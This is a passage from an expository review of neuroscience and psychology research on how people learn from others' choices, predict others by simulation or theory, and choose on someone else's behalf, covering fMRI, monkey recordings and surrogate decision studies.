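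A test that compares machines from two separate games could provide stronger evidence. An imitator knows only how often the man chose each machine over the others in the same game, whereas someone who has inferred the foods can compare any two machines. Collette and colleagues made this argument to the referees, but their experiment did not include this test.

### Whose tastes the brain signal followed

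To find out whose tastes the brain signals reflected, the researchers calculated what each machine was worth to the observed man on every trial. The dmPFC signal rose with this value about equally whether the observer was watching the similar man or the dissimilar one. It therefore reflected *agent-referential value*, the value of an option according to the observed person's preferences. If a region tracked value according to the observer's own tastes, its signal should have risen with the man's value when she watched the similar man and fallen when she watched the dissimilar one, but no region showed this pattern.

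Andrew often picks the machines he values, so the signal might only have reflected how often he chose them. Collette and colleagues therefore compared the two models within the dmPFC. The inverse model explained activity in the front part much better than the imitation model did.

No region's activity tracked the observer's own tastes, but this result is less informative because fMRI can easily miss a weak signal. Participants also had to use their own tastes at some point. When they chose for themselves after watching the dissimilar man, activity in an area further forward in the medial prefrontal cortex did track the chosen machine's value to them.

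The researchers also measured how far each observed choice moved the participant's beliefs about the chosen machine, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

size of update = sum over foods of new probability × ln(new probability / old probability)

For machine A in the first table, this is about 0.013. The size of the update correlated with activity in the TPJ/pSTS, where Suzuki and colleagues had found the sAPE. It also correlated with activity in the dorsal (upper) striatum and the pre-supplementary motor area (pre-SMA), which lies on the midline behind the dmPFC signal. The imitation model's prediction errors did not correlate significantly with activity anywhere.

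In the first version of the paper, Collette and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons only within 12-millimetre spheres around locations from their laboratory's earlier work. The referees objected that this left too much room for choosing favourable spheres, and doubted that anybody could have predicted such exact locations for the first study of its kind. The researchers switched to whole-brain correction, and their main results remained significant. The referees also thought the 10-millimetre limit on head movement was too lax. The researchers answered that no included participant moved more than one voxel, or three millimetres, between scans.

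Participants with a stronger dmPFC signal for the dissimilar man's values tended to do better at the game after watching him, with a correlation of 0.39. With 43 participants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. The correlation between performance and the update signal in the TPJ/pSTS was 0.17, which was not significant. Collette and colleagues do not report testing whether the two correlations differ, so these results are not good evidence that only the dmPFC matters for success.

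The measure of success is also imperfect. It compared how often the participant chose her best, middle and worst machines with how often the man chose his, and it depended strongly on how often she chose the middle machine over the worst. A participant who dislikes Lays almost as much as pigs' feet has little reason to prefer the middle machine to the worst, so she could get a low score even if she had inferred the foods perfectly.

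It is still unclear whether people need this part of the dmPFC to learn from others' choices. Kang and colleagues aimed their magnetic pulses near the pre-SMA, about three centimetres behind the peak of Collette's value signal, so their results may be better evidence about the update signal than about agent-referential value.

### Learning about the machines or about the man

If a woman knows that her friend is vegetarian and sees him order the soup, she can infer that it probably contains no meat. If she knows the ingredients but not his diet, she can use the same choice to infer something about what he likes. Both inferences are possible because the value of an option to him depends on what it contains and what he likes.

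Participants in the slot machine game already knew how much the man liked each food and inferred the probabilities. Learning someone's values is the reverse problem. In Jern and colleagues' experiments, for example, people could see the candies in each bag and inferred how much the chooser liked them.

The dmPFC signal that Collette and colleagues found combines tastes that participants already knew with payouts that they were learning, so it does not show how anyone learns the tastes. The study is easy to misread on this point, partly because researchers often use "inverse reinforcement learning" to mean learning other people's values from their actions, as *Selective observation following betrayal shapes the social inference landscape* does. Collette and colleagues' use of the term is defensible too, because their participants inferred hidden rewards from behaviour.

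An observer who knew neither Andrew's tastes nor the machines' payouts could not tell from his choices which machine was best for her. Andrew may keep choosing A because it gives out pigs' feet and he loves them, or because it gives out Cheetos and he loves those. Swapping both his values for the two foods and the foods' probabilities on every machine would not change his choices. But A would be the observer's worst machine in the first case and her best in the second.

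Participants did learn each man's values in the first phase of the experiment, when they watched him choose between foods they could see. The researchers also scanned participants during this phase but left the brain results for a separate paper.

### Later experiments

Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2025), in *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, also had people learn others' tastes first and then use their choices to find hidden rewards. They recruited 150 people for an online game about collecting gems. Participants saw one character always go for yellow gems and another for purple ones. The gems then disappeared from view, and participants saw which path each character took before choosing their own. Participants followed the character who shared their taste on 126 of 144 paths.

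This shows that people can use what they have learned about someone's tastes to decide whether to follow them. But copying the like-minded character was enough to succeed, so participants did not have to infer which gem lay at the end of each path. A game with only the other character would be a better test of that inference.

When everyone wants the same thing, people may not infer each other's values at all. *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (Najar, Bonnet and colleagues, 2020) describes two experiments, with 24 and 44 people, in which participants learned which of two symbols was more likely to win them a point. They saw the outcomes of their own choices, but they saw another player's choices without the outcomes. When the other player was skilled, the best model was *value shaping*, in which participants treat that player's choice as if it had earned them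 a reward. It did better than a model in which participants infer the other player's values and use them to bias their own decisions. A third experiment with 302 people and a different design gave the same result.

Value shaping uses the same update as Collette's imitation model, but applies it to the values that the participant also learns from her own rewards. The two studies are compatible, because both players in Najar's experiments wanted points, so a participant gained little from considering what the other player wanted. The inverse model that Najar and colleagues rejected also differs from Collette's, in which the participant infers what each option yields and then values it by her own tastes.

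Najar and colleagues also included an unskilled player, who picked the better symbol only 20% of the time. His choices were as informative as those of the skilled player, who picked it 80% of the time, because participants could have done the opposite of what he did. But a model in which participants ignored the unskilled player best described their choices with him. Collette's participants, by contrast, learned well from a man whose choices were bad for them, perhaps because they knew his reasons.

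Participants in these experiments often watch someone who is still learning and may have wrong beliefs. Collette's full model avoids part of this difficulty by assuming that the observer and the man start with the same beliefs. In *Social Learning via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ortmann, Dutt and Luhmann (2024) built a simulated observer whose beliefs can differ from the other player's. It infers the rewards of two options together with that player's learning rate and β. After 40 trials, its estimates of how he valued the options were accurate on average, even when it had not seen his choice or his reward on ten of those trials. But it did see most of his rewards. Ortmann and colleagues also tested it only in simulations, so it is not yet evidence about how people learn.

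## Whether people predict others with their own decision system

Participants in Collette and colleagues' experiment had to make sense of a decision based on tastes they didn't share in order to learn anything from Andrew's choice of slot machine. They may have imagined loving pigs' feet and used their own decision process to work out what they would choose. Or they may have reasoned from general knowledge, for instance that people go back to whatever gives them the food they like. Philosophers and psychologists have argued about these two possibilities since the 1980s.

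### Two accounts of the same prediction

Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced *simulation theory* in 1986, and Alvin Goldman soon took it up. It is a more general form of the direct recruitment hypothesis that Suzuki and colleagues started from. The theory holds that an observer imagines having another person's beliefs and desires, decides what he would do, and attributes that decision to the other person instead of acting on it. Alison Gopnik, Henry Wellman and others defend *theory-theory*, the view that people apply general knowledge about minds, much of it tacit. For example, they might know that someone who wants a newspaper and believes the corner shop sells them will usually go there.

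The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates the difference with an aeroplane. An engineer who wants to know how the aeroplane will behave in a storm can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory, or build a model and test it. According to simulation theory, people predicting each other don't have to build a model, because each already has a similar mind to use as one.

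Daniel Dennett objected that simulation might just be a form of theorizing. If he imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagines depends on what he knows about physics, and imagining being another person could work the same way. Heal and Goldman replied that people are much more like each other than like bridges, so an observer can run a process similar to another person's without knowing how it works. A theorist would have to know something about that process.

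The Bayesian models of the maze and food-truck experiments do not establish whether people predict others with their own decision system. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum presented inverse planning as a formal version of people's theory of mind, but acknowledged that observers might instead invert their own planning process. Gordon (2025) argues in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory* that this would take fewer resources, since a brain that can already plan does not need to store a separate theory of planning. That is a reason to take simulation seriously, but a rough theory could also take few resources, and brains may well store some information twice.

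### What mistakes can reveal

Both methods can produce correct predictions, so mistakes are often more informative. Saxe (2005) argues in *Against simulation* that many of people's mistakes about others match their beliefs about how minds work. In one experiment, a four-year-old and an adult watched someone move a bead, under cover, from a dish of red and green beads into a bag. Only the child knew that the bead was green. When asked what colour the adult thought it was, most children said red. A child who simulated the adult might have said that the adult didn't know, or might have said green if she forgot to set aside her own knowledge. "Red" makes more sense if she believes that people who don't know something get it wrong.

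Adults make comparable mistakes. Kruger and Gilovich asked husbands and wives how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage. People claimed about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but predicted that their spouses would claim more responsibility for the good events and less for the bad ones. If they had simply used their own decision system to predict their spouses' answers, they should have expected their spouses to claim similar responsibility for both.

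Simulation theorists can explain some errors as the result of wrong inputs. For example, people often assume that others know what they themselves know, as would happen if they failed to remove their own knowledge before simulating. Saxe accepts this explanation for that error but not for the beads or the marriages. Short and Riggs (2016) disagree in *Defending Simulation Theory Against the Argument from Error*, where they argue against the charge that the theory cannot explain systematic errors.

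*Framing and the theory-simulation controversy. Predicting people's decisions* (2002) reports an earlier test in which people predicted how often others would take a sure amount of money over an even chance of double that amount. Their predictions for €0.75 and €18 were quite accurate when they saw both amounts side by side, and less accurate when they saw only one. This looks more like theory than simulation, because someone simulating a choice should need to see only that choice, whereas seeing both amounts could remind someone using a theory that the size of the stakes matters.

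Saxe's argument also suggests a test that could favour simulation. Suppose an experimenter biases how someone values things without her noticing. If she predicts other people by using the same valuation process, her predictions should show the bias. If she relies on general knowledge, they should not, because she doesn't know about the bias and so has no reason to attribute it to others.

### Shifting people's taste for risk

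In *Deciding to simulate*, Stuchlý, Bavard and Gluth (2026) ran this test in three preregistered online experiments. Participants chose between a few guaranteed points and a gamble that gave either more points or none. In the first stage, everyone made 104 choices for themselves. One group saw mostly attractive gambles, with high chances of winning, and the other mostly poor ones. Both groups then faced the same 100 trials, in which the gambles were on average about as good as the guaranteed points.

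A middling gamble looks worse to someone who has just seen a lot of good ones. The researchers therefore expected the group used to poor gambles to accept more of the new ones. In the control experiment, participants kept choosing for themselves. In Experiment 1, they predicted the choices of an "average, typical person". In Experiment 2, they predicted the choices of two people from short descriptions, one of a risk-seeker who speeds, bets a day's income on sport and puts money into volatile stocks, and the other of a cautious person who sticks to the speed limit and uses a savings account.

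The table shows, in standard deviations, how many more gambles the group used to poor gambles accepted, or predicted someone else would accept, than the group used to good gambles. The last column shows how closely people's predictions followed their own choices in the first stage, and lists the group used to good gambles first.

| Whose choices | Participants | Difference between groups | p | Correlation with own earlier choices |
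|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 266 | 0.22 | 0.076 | 0.78 / 0.70 |
| Average person | 266 | 0.45 | < 0.001 | 0.24 / 0.29 |
| Cautious person | 199 | 0.59 | < 0.001 | 0.42 / 0.29 |
| Risk-seeker | The same 199 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.09 / 0.01 |

The bias carried over to predictions about the average person and the cautious one, but not detectably to predictions about the risk-seeker. Participants' memories of their own behaviour don't easily explain the first two results. The group used to good gambles had just accepted many of them, so reasoning from memory should have led its members to expect many acceptances from others too, but they predicted fewer than the other group did. The correlations are weaker evidence for simulation, because a cautious participant might believe that most people are cautious.

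The bias was only close to significant in people's own choices (first row), where it was supposed to start. It was clearer in the first trials of the second stage and then faded. Stuchlý and colleagues suggest that people may be even more susceptible to the bias when they predict someone else. But different people took part in each experiment, and the difference between 0.22 and 0.45 is small enough that it could easily be chance.

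### Valuation or habit

The researchers also used a *drift diffusion model* to find which part of the decision had changed. In this model, a person builds up noisy evidence for each option and responds when the total reaches one of two thresholds, here "accept" or "refuse". The evidence builds faster when one option is clearly better, so easy decisions are quick. Someone can accept more gambles because she values them more, or because she starts out closer to "accept" before she looks at the options. These two causes produce different patterns of choices and response times, so the researchers could use the model to distinguish them.

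The main measure of valuation was the parameter α. The model treats the utility of x points as x to the power α, so the square-root utility in the background section corresponds to an α of 0.5. Suppose someone can have 15 points for sure or an even chance of 40. At α = 0.8 the sure points are worth 8.7 and the gamble 9.6, so she would rather gamble. At α = 0.6 they are worth 5.1 and 4.6, and she would rather play safe. (The full model also lets people distort the probabilities.)

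In the control experiment, α was higher in the group used to poor gambles, as the researchers expected. But this group also started closer to "refuse", apparently out of habit after turning down so many gambles. These opposing effects may explain why people's own choices shifted so little. The same difference in α appeared in predictions for the average person and the cautious person, while the habit carried over less strongly. This makes the weak control result less worrying, although the researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the data.

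The model showed no credible difference in α for the risk-seeker, but the 95% range for that difference, −0.34 to 0.33, includes a shift about as large as those for the other two people. The choice data are also compatible with a modest bias. If participants expected the risk-seeker to take almost any gamble, a bias would also have been hard to detect.

A theory-theorist could object that the bias may arise outside the decision process. If a 50% chance looks poor after a run of better ones, someone who reasons that cautious people refuse poor gambles will also predict more refusals. Stuchlý and colleagues mention that the shift in α might come from how people encode the numbers. The results for the risk-seeker count somewhat against this explanation, since participants saw the same numbers whoever they were predicting. The experiment therefore supports simulation, but less decisively than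 if we knew exactly where the bias arose.

### How long a prediction takes

If people use their own decision system to predict another person's choices, they should take longer to predict decisions that the other person would find hard. Bavard and colleagues tested this in their experiment on dividing points. After watching a dictator, each observer predicted four new decisions, two that the dictator had made quickly and two that the dictator had made slowly. Observers took longer to predict the slow decisions, even though nobody had told them which ones were slow.

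To check whether this was just because some decisions are hard for everyone, the researchers separated the dictators whose ideal division was close to the observer's own from those with a different ideal. When observers had earlier made the same choices for themselves, they were not significantly slower on the decisions that were slow for the dissimilar dictators. But they did slow down on those decisions when predicting these dictators, provided they had seen the dictator's choices or response times. Without that information, observers slowed down on a dictator's slow decisions only if the dictator was similar to them, presumably because they fell back on their own preferences.

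So observers can evaluate options by someone else's preferences, and they take longer when the options are closer in value to that person, as simulation with altered inputs predicts. But an observer who doesn't simulate, and has instead worked out that the dictator likes to keep about 65% of the points, might also take longer when two options are about equally far from 65%. The response times are therefore better evidence of whose preferences people use than of how they use them.

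### A monkey's neurons and its partner's choices

Recordings from single neurons can show more directly whether predicting a choice involves the same steps as making one. In *Primate Amygdala Neurons Simulate Decision Processes of Social Partners*, Grabenhorst, Báez-Mendoza and colleagues (2019) recorded from the amygdala, a group of nuclei in the temporal lobe, in two monkeys. Each faced a partner monkey across a touch screen, and they took turns choosing between two pictures. In each pair, one picture gave a large reward of juice 85% of the time and the other 15% of the time. The monkeys had separate pairs at first and swapped them halfway through, so each could benefit from watching the other's choices. After the swap, the recorded monkeys found the better picture in fewer trials than they had needed with their first pair.

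Of 205 neurons, 127 tracked how valuable a picture was, largely in the same way whether the monkey had learned the value from its own rewards or by watching. By contrast, the activity of 37 neurons predicted the monkey's own choice and that of 31 predicted its partner's, but only nine predicted both. At the researchers' threshold, chance would produce about ten neurons that seemed to predict the partner's choice. The activity that predicted the partner's choice came before the partner reached for a picture. This timing distinguishes these cells from *mirror neurons*, which respond both when a monkey acts and when it sees another do the same thing.

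Grabenhorst and colleagues call these cells "simulation neurons" because their activity on the partner's turns had three features of a decision in progress. The values of the two pictures pushed activity in opposite directions, as if the options were competing. The signal for the partner's choice was stronger when one picture was clearly better. In 22 neurons, activity first reflected value and then the coming choice. The same features appeared when the monkey decided for itself.

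Whether this counts as simulation depends on the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia's working definition requires people to reuse the mechanism behind their own decisions, and in the amygdala only the value signals seem to be shared. A monkey's own choices and its predictions of its partner's choices appear to come from separate circuits that work in the same way. Heal imagined a similar case, with one mechanism for real decisions and another for imagined ones, and thought it should still count as simulation. Separate circuits would let a monkey work out its partner's choice without itself reaching for the picture. They would be hard to tell apart with fMRI because the two kinds of neuron lie close together.

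This is good evidence that a primate brain can predict a choice using something like its own decision process, but weaker evidence about how people handle unfamiliar tastes. Both monkeys wanted juice, so the observer never had to adopt a preference it did not have. The researchers also did not disrupt the neurons, so it is unclear whether the monkeys needed them for prediction.

### When people stop simulating

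Many researchers now expect that people use some mixture of simulation and theory. Heal proposed that people simulate reasoning but need theory for effects that do not depend on reasons. Someone can imagine wanting sushi and work out that a friend who wants it will ring the sushi restaurant, but he can't use imagination to predict how an unfamiliar drug will affect her. Saxe suggests that people use theory to set up a simulation, by deciding which of their own beliefs to replace and with what.

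The risk experiments fit that arrangement fairly well. Participants needed some general knowledge to infer a person's attitude to gambles from a savings account and careful driving. They then seem to have compared the options for this cautious person using a valuation that still carried their own bias. That bias is hard to explain if people rely only on a theory of others. Simulation alone has trouble explaining Kruger and Gilovich's study of married couples, where people's beliefs about self-serving spouses apparently overrode what they would have said themselves.

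It is less clear why the risk-seeker was different. People may simulate only those who resemble them, and participants were on average more cautious than the researchers had expected. But if similarity were the whole explanation, the more cautious half of the participants should have relied more on their own tendencies when predicting the cautious person, and there was no strong sign that they did. Another possibility is that participants found it hard to imagine being the risk-seeker, and reasoned about him without putting themselves in his place. They did not simply assume he would take a fixed share of the gambles, because a model of that strategy fitted their predictions worse than one in which they considered each gamble.

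Gordon proposes more generally that people start by treating the facts and values that guide their own actions as shared, and make corrections only when a prediction fails. If a man absorbed in his phone walks into a puddle, an observer stops assuming that he knew it was there. Stuchlý's participants never found out whether their predictions were right, so they could correct only for what the descriptions suggested. The researchers also didn't ask them how similar or how easy to imagine each person seemed. If participants watched a risk-seeker make a hundred choices, they might find him easier to simulate, and the bias might appear. Or they might learn his habits so well that they no longer needed to simulate him.

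## How the brain computes value when choosing for someone else

If a friend is running late for lunch, someone may have to order for her. This is a *delegated choice*, in which one person chooses for another based on the other's preferences. The person ordering needs an idea of what she likes, as he would to predict her order, but he also has to act on her tastes and set aside his own reaction to the menu. He gives up nothing by ordering well, so the task tests something different from generosity.

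Choices about delayed money make the conflict easy to measure. Suppose a patient woman with a discount rate of 0.01 can have $12 today or $24 in 30 days. The $24 is worth about $18.50 to her now, $6.50 more than the immediate $12, so she prefers to wait. Her impatient partner has a discount rate of 0.05. The $24 is worth only $9.60 to him now, $2.40 less than the $12, so he prefers the money today. When she chooses for him, she should take the $12 she would refuse for herself, even though her own preference is stronger than his.

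### Two regions that exchange roles

In *An Agent Independent Axis for Executed and Modeled Choice in Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, Nicolle, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2012) scanned people making choices like these. They estimated the discount rates of 87 volunteers from an online questionnaire, picked the ten most patient and the ten least patient, and paired each patient person with an impatient one. Participants learned their partner's preferences by trial and error from the partner's questionnaire answers. The partners then met, and each watched the other's scan from the operator's room.

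In the scanner, participants made choices in blocks of 40. In some blocks they chose for themselves, and in others they chose as their partner would have. At the end, the researchers paid out one choice of each kind, giving the participant the outcome of a choice made for themselves and the partner the outcome of a choice made on the partner's behalf. They analysed data from 19 people, after excluding one whose choices still differed from the partner's on 30% of trials at the end of training.

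For every trial, the researchers calculated how much more the participant valued her preferred option than the other one, and did the same for her partner. They had chosen the pairs and the amounts to make these two value differences nearly unrelated (the average correlation was −0.11), so they could use one regression to look for both in the same brain activity.

When participants chose for themselves, vmPFC activity rose with their own value difference. Activity in the dmPFC rose with the partner's value difference, although the partner's preferences had no bearing on the choice. When participants chose for the partner, the two regions exchanged roles. In the example above, the signals would follow these amounts:

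| Region | She chooses for herself | She chooses for her partner |
|---|---|---|
| vmPFC | $6.50 (her own) | $2.40 (her partner's) |
| dmPFC | $2.40 (her partner's) | $6.50 (her own) |

Nicolle and colleagues propose an axis from *executed* value, which governs the current choice, to *modelled* value, which a person works out but doesn't act on. If the vmPFC instead handled a person's own preferences and the dmPFC other people's, each row would show the same amount twice.

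To test this, they measured activity at five points from the bottom of the region to the top. The balance between executed and modelled value changed steadily along this line (t = 6.28), but the balance between self and other did not (t = −1.06). The difference between the two slopes was also significant. They found a similar gradient around the TPJ. To check the exchange itself, they located the strongest signals in one kind of block and tested the same locations in the other, which kept them from picking locations that happened to fit.

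Enjoyment of helping doesn't explain why vmPFC activity during choices for others would follow the partner's discount rate and stop following the participant's own. Some researchers had attributed the activity to this enjoyment.

The purpose of the dmPFC signal is less clear. Nicolle and colleagues suggest that people may need to work out preferences they aren't acting on whenever they plan ahead, since planning requires predicting their own later choices. But they also mention that a participant choosing for her partner might be imagining how her own values would sway him, in which case she would be thinking about him rather than herself. The analysis also measured only how strongly the person whose preferences didn't count would favour one option, not which one, so it doesn't show that the dmPFC encoded which option that person would pick.

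### Buying films for Todd

Participants in Nicolle's experiment knew their partner's preferences well, but Janowski (2012), in *Computational Biases in Decision-Making*, describes an experiment run with Camerer and Rangel in which participants knew much less. The 32 participants, all men, read a short description of a former student called Todd, who liked rock climbing and whose favourite film was *Braveheart*. They then bid for 100 DVDs on his behalf, using $10 of his money. After each bid, they learned how far it was from Todd's own bid. About three months later, they bid for the same films with $10 of their own money.

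In both sessions, the same part of the vmPFC responded more to films with higher bids, and Janowski found no significant difference between the sessions in how strongly the response increased with the bid. This fits the idea that the vmPFC follows executed value, because the bid could determine what somebody bought in both sessions.

The participants' bids for Todd also depended on their own tastes, at least as much as on his. The two influences are hard to separate because almost everyone likes certain films and dislikes certain others, so a bid that matches both people's tastes could come from either. Janowski therefore ran the regression twice. When she credited the overlap to Todd's tastes, his bids had a weight of 0.52 and the participant's own bids 0.55. When she credited it to the participant's, the weights were 0.24 and 0.81.

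While participants were bidding for Todd, vmPFC activity also followed their own valuations, even after Janowski controlled for their bids for him. This fits somewhat poorly with the executed-value account, under which participants' own preferences should be irrelevant. However, bids came in steps of $2, so a participant who thought one film was worth $5.10 to Todd and another $6.90 would bid $6 for both. If the participant's own taste had influenced those estimates, it would still predict the difference between them, which was lost in the bids.

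Janowski also proposes that people might combine the two sets of preferences by starting from their own value for a film and adding an estimate of how much Todd's value differs from it. Activity in the *inferior parietal lobule* (IPL), next to the TPJ, correlated with this difference. The IPL was also more closely coupled to the vmPFC when participants bid for Todd than when they bid for themselves.

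This procedure is plausible, but the analysis can't distinguish it from a simpler one. Janowski's model included the participant's bid for himself and the difference between that bid and his bid for Todd. With his own bid held constant, the difference rises by a dollar for every dollar added to the bid for Todd. The same result would therefore appear if IPL activity tracked the estimated value to Todd and the brain never calculated a difference.

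### Points that spare someone else a noise

*Spatial gradient in value representation along the medial prefrontal cortex* (Sul, Tobler and colleagues, 2015) reports a result that seems to contradict Nicolle's. Thirty people learned by trial and error which of two pictures was more likely to earn points, with chances of 70% and 30%. An unpleasant noise was due to play after the task, and the points shortened it for the participant, another person or both, depending on the condition.

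Signals for the value of points to the participant were stronger in lower parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, and signals for the value of points to the other person were stronger higher up. Some participants, the prosocial group, learned equally well for both people, while others learned well only for themselves. The shift from self signals to other signals was more gradual in the prosocial group. According to a news report on the study, Packham's *Scientists observe altruism and selfishness in brain activity* (2015), the groups differed mainly when they chose for the other person.

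The participants acted on every one of these choices, so if the vmPFC only tracks executed value, the signals for both people should have been equally low in the medial prefrontal cortex. But unlike Nicolle's experiment, this one didn't require participants to learn the other person's tastes, because everyone dislikes a loud noise. Participants instead differed in how much they cared about sparing someone else. A selfish participant may have had little reason to value the other person's points, which would have left little executed value for the vmPFC to track.

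Sul and colleagues associate the vmPFC with valuation regardless of who benefits, and the dmPFC with more general processing about other people, so they do not divide the area neatly between self and other. A study that Piva and colleagues cite is even harder to reconcile with the idea that lower regions handle value for oneself. In that study, a lower part of the anterior cingulate cortex tracked prediction errors specifically when people were learning on someone else's behalf.

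### A pattern common to both people

In *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value*, Piva, Velnoskey and colleagues (2019) asked whether the brain uses the same activity pattern for a person's own values and for someone else's. In one experiment, 20 participants made choices about delayed money for themselves and for a partner whose patience was very different from their own. In another, 21 participants made choices about risk for themselves and for a fictional partner whose preferences the researchers had copied from the participant's own. Ten people took part in both experiments.

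The researchers told participants in the delay experiment to choose for their partner however they wished. Participants followed the partner's preferences even though they hadn't been told to. The best-fitting model had separate discount rates for self and partner but a single β, the parameter for choice consistency, so participants seem to have chosen about as consistently for the partner as for themselves.

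In both experiments, vmPFC activity rose with the value difference between the chosen and rejected options, while dmPFC activity fell. The researchers then trained a *pattern classifier*, a program that sorts trials using activity across many small volumes of tissue. It could use dmPFC activity to distinguish choices with a large value difference from those with a small one. A classifier trained on people's choices for themselves also worked on their choices for the partner, and vice versa. In the ten people who did both experiments, it mostly worked across delay and risk as well. Classifiers using vmPFC activity did not perform significantly better than chance.

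The delay experiment is more informative than the risk experiment, where a participant whose partner shares her attitude to risk can choose for the partner as if for herself. Even in the delay experiment, the shared pattern may have little to do with value. Decisions between options of similar value are hard whoever they are for, so a brain signal that tracks difficulty would also carry over between people and tasks. Piva and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule this out. Their results held when they controlled for response times, but participants had to wait five seconds before answering, which made response time a poor measure of difficulty.

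Jin had participants choose cooperative partners for themselves or for another person, and found distinct activity patterns for the two kinds of choice in the TPJ, the striatum and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. The cingulate region is close to the area where Piva's classifier worked.

Piva's study also found that participants whose dmPFC patterns for self and partner were more alike reported more antisocial attitudes, with a correlation of 0.40. This seems to conflict with Sul's study, in which prosocial participants showed less separation between self and other. The results could both be right, because caring about somebody and keeping track of how their tastes differ from one's own are separate abilities. But Piva's correlation comes from 31 people, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.66.

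### Comparing the accounts

| Account | Main evidence for it | Main evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Region by agent: vmPFC for one's own values, dmPFC for other people's | Sul and colleagues found own values lower down and others' values higher up | Nicolle and colleagues found that the regions exchange people |
| Region by role: vmPFC for executed value, dmPFC for modelled value | The same exchange in Nicolle and colleagues | Piva and colleagues found no modelled value in their main analysis |
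| Gradient: a gradual shift from self to other, which depends on how prosocial someone is | Sul and colleagues found a more gradual shift in prosocial people | Nicolle and colleagues found no slope from self to other |
| Common code: the same dmPFC pattern for both people's values | Classifiers in Piva and colleagues worked across people and tasks | The pattern may reflect difficulty, and Jin found distinct patterns nearby |

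The evidence against the role account is weaker than it looks. Piva and colleagues tested for modelled value with a single regressor, the difference in value between the two options. Nicolle and colleagues had entered each option's value separately and then compared the two effects. When Piva and colleagues used that method, they found modelled value in the dmPFC, though further back than in the original study. This partly replicates the original result, but the finding depends on a choice of analysis that should not matter much.

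As in the research on prediction errors, some of the remaining conflict arises because researchers use the name "dmPFC" for different places. The area where Piva and colleagues found that activity fell as the value difference rose is three to four centimetres behind and above the area where Nicolle and colleagues found a signal for the partner's preferences. Nicolle and colleagues also saw activity in that rear area fall as the executed value difference rose. Piva and colleagues found that an area near the front, less than two centimetres from Nicolle's, was more active when participants chose for a partner whose patience differed from their own than when they chose for themselves. The two studies therefore agree fairly well if the front area helps people consider preferences other than those they would normally act on, and the rear area responds to close decisions.

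In their review *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior*, Klein-Flügge, Bongioanni and Rushworth (2022) also argue that there are several distinct regions here, which represent value in more complex ways than researchers had assumed. One of the three also co-authored Nicolle's study.

The medial prefrontal cortex can show a gradient from low to high even when choices don't involve other people. *Choice-relevant information transformation along a ventrodorsal axis in the medial prefrontal cortex* (Maisson, Cash-Padgett and colleagues, 2021) reports recordings from neurons in four areas while macaques made risky choices. The higher the area, the easier it was to decode 12 features of the task from the neurons' activity. If the human brain is similar, Piva's classifiers may have worked better in the dmPFC than in the vmPFC for reasons unrelated to choosing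 for others. Scanner images of the vmPFC are also prone to distortion, so a classifier's failure there is weak evidence that the information is missing.

*Social Observation Increases Functional Segregation between MPFC Subregions Predicting Prosocial Consumer Decisions* offers another way to reconcile some of the findings. It proposes that the vmPFC computes the value of options for another person only when choosers know that person's tastes well, as in Nicolle's experiment, or rely on their own tastes, as many of Janowski's participants did. This explanation fits both studies, but it was proposed after their results were known. Researchers could test it by scanning the same people before and after they learn a partner's preferences. If it is right, vmPFC activity should track the partner's values only after learning, unless participants were already using their own tastes as a guide.

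More recent work gives the role account some support but raises doubt about whether the vmPFC signal represents value. In *Policy shaping based on the learned preferences of others* (2025), people made risky choices while being observed and took into account what others would do. Their vmPFC activity followed the final probability of each choice, after this social adjustment. In Nicolle's experiment, a larger value difference also made the choice more certain, so the vmPFC signal there could equally have reflected what the participant was about to do.

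None of these experiments shows that choosing for someone else depends on the vmPFC. However, *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of studies of people with vmPFC damage, reports that these patients show less concern for other people's payoffs in economic games.

### How well people choose for others

People can choose accurately for someone else when the preference is simple and they get feedback. In Piva's delay experiment, participants predicted 89% of the partner's choices during training, even though the researchers had picked trials on which participants who followed their own preferences would be right at most half the time. The 88% accuracy in the risk experiment is much weaker evidence of this ability, because the correct choices there matched the participant's own preferences.

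Janowski's participants did much worse with films. The bids they made for Todd correlated with his actual bids only 0.06 more, on average, than the bids they made for themselves. They did not improve between the first and second halves of the trials, despite feedback on every film. A discount rate applies to any amount and any delay, but someone who learns that Todd dislikes one thriller can infer little about what he will think of the next comedy.

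When a patient is too ill to decide about treatment, a relative often has to. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies of such surrogates in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). Across about 2,600 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates correctly predicted the patient's wishes in hypothetical scenarios 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment preferences with them. Random guessing would get half of yes-or-no questions right, and always giving the most popular answer would do better, so surrogates seem to know rather little about what the particular patient wants.

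Surrogates' mistakes resemble those of Janowski's film buyers. In *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments* (2001), Fagerlin and colleagues asked surrogates what they would want for themselves and what the patient would want. The surrogates' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the patient's. Yet surrogates who assumed that the patient agreed with them were right more often than those who assumed the patient did not. People's own wishes are still useful evidence when they know little about someone else's, but it is hard for them to know when to stop relying on that evidence.

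## Copying actions or inferring goals: how the brain decides

A surrogate has to act on someone else's goals, but people more often watch others to decide what to choose for themselves. Gonzalez and Chang, in *Arbitrating Computational Models of Observational Learning*, give the example of a traveller who wants to order food but can't read the menu. She can order the same dish as the person ahead of her, though she may not enjoy it. Or she can work out what the other customers want and follow one whose goal is like hers.

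Ordering the same dish is *imitation*, or repeating another person's actions. Working out the person's goal and choosing what serves it is *emulation*. (Morishita and Suzuki instead use "emulation" for learning from the rewards other people receive, which doesn't require inferring their goals.) Imitation requires little more than memory, but it doesn't help if the dish has sold out. Emulation still works when the options change, but the traveller needs some idea of what each dish contains and how people's goals lead to their orders.

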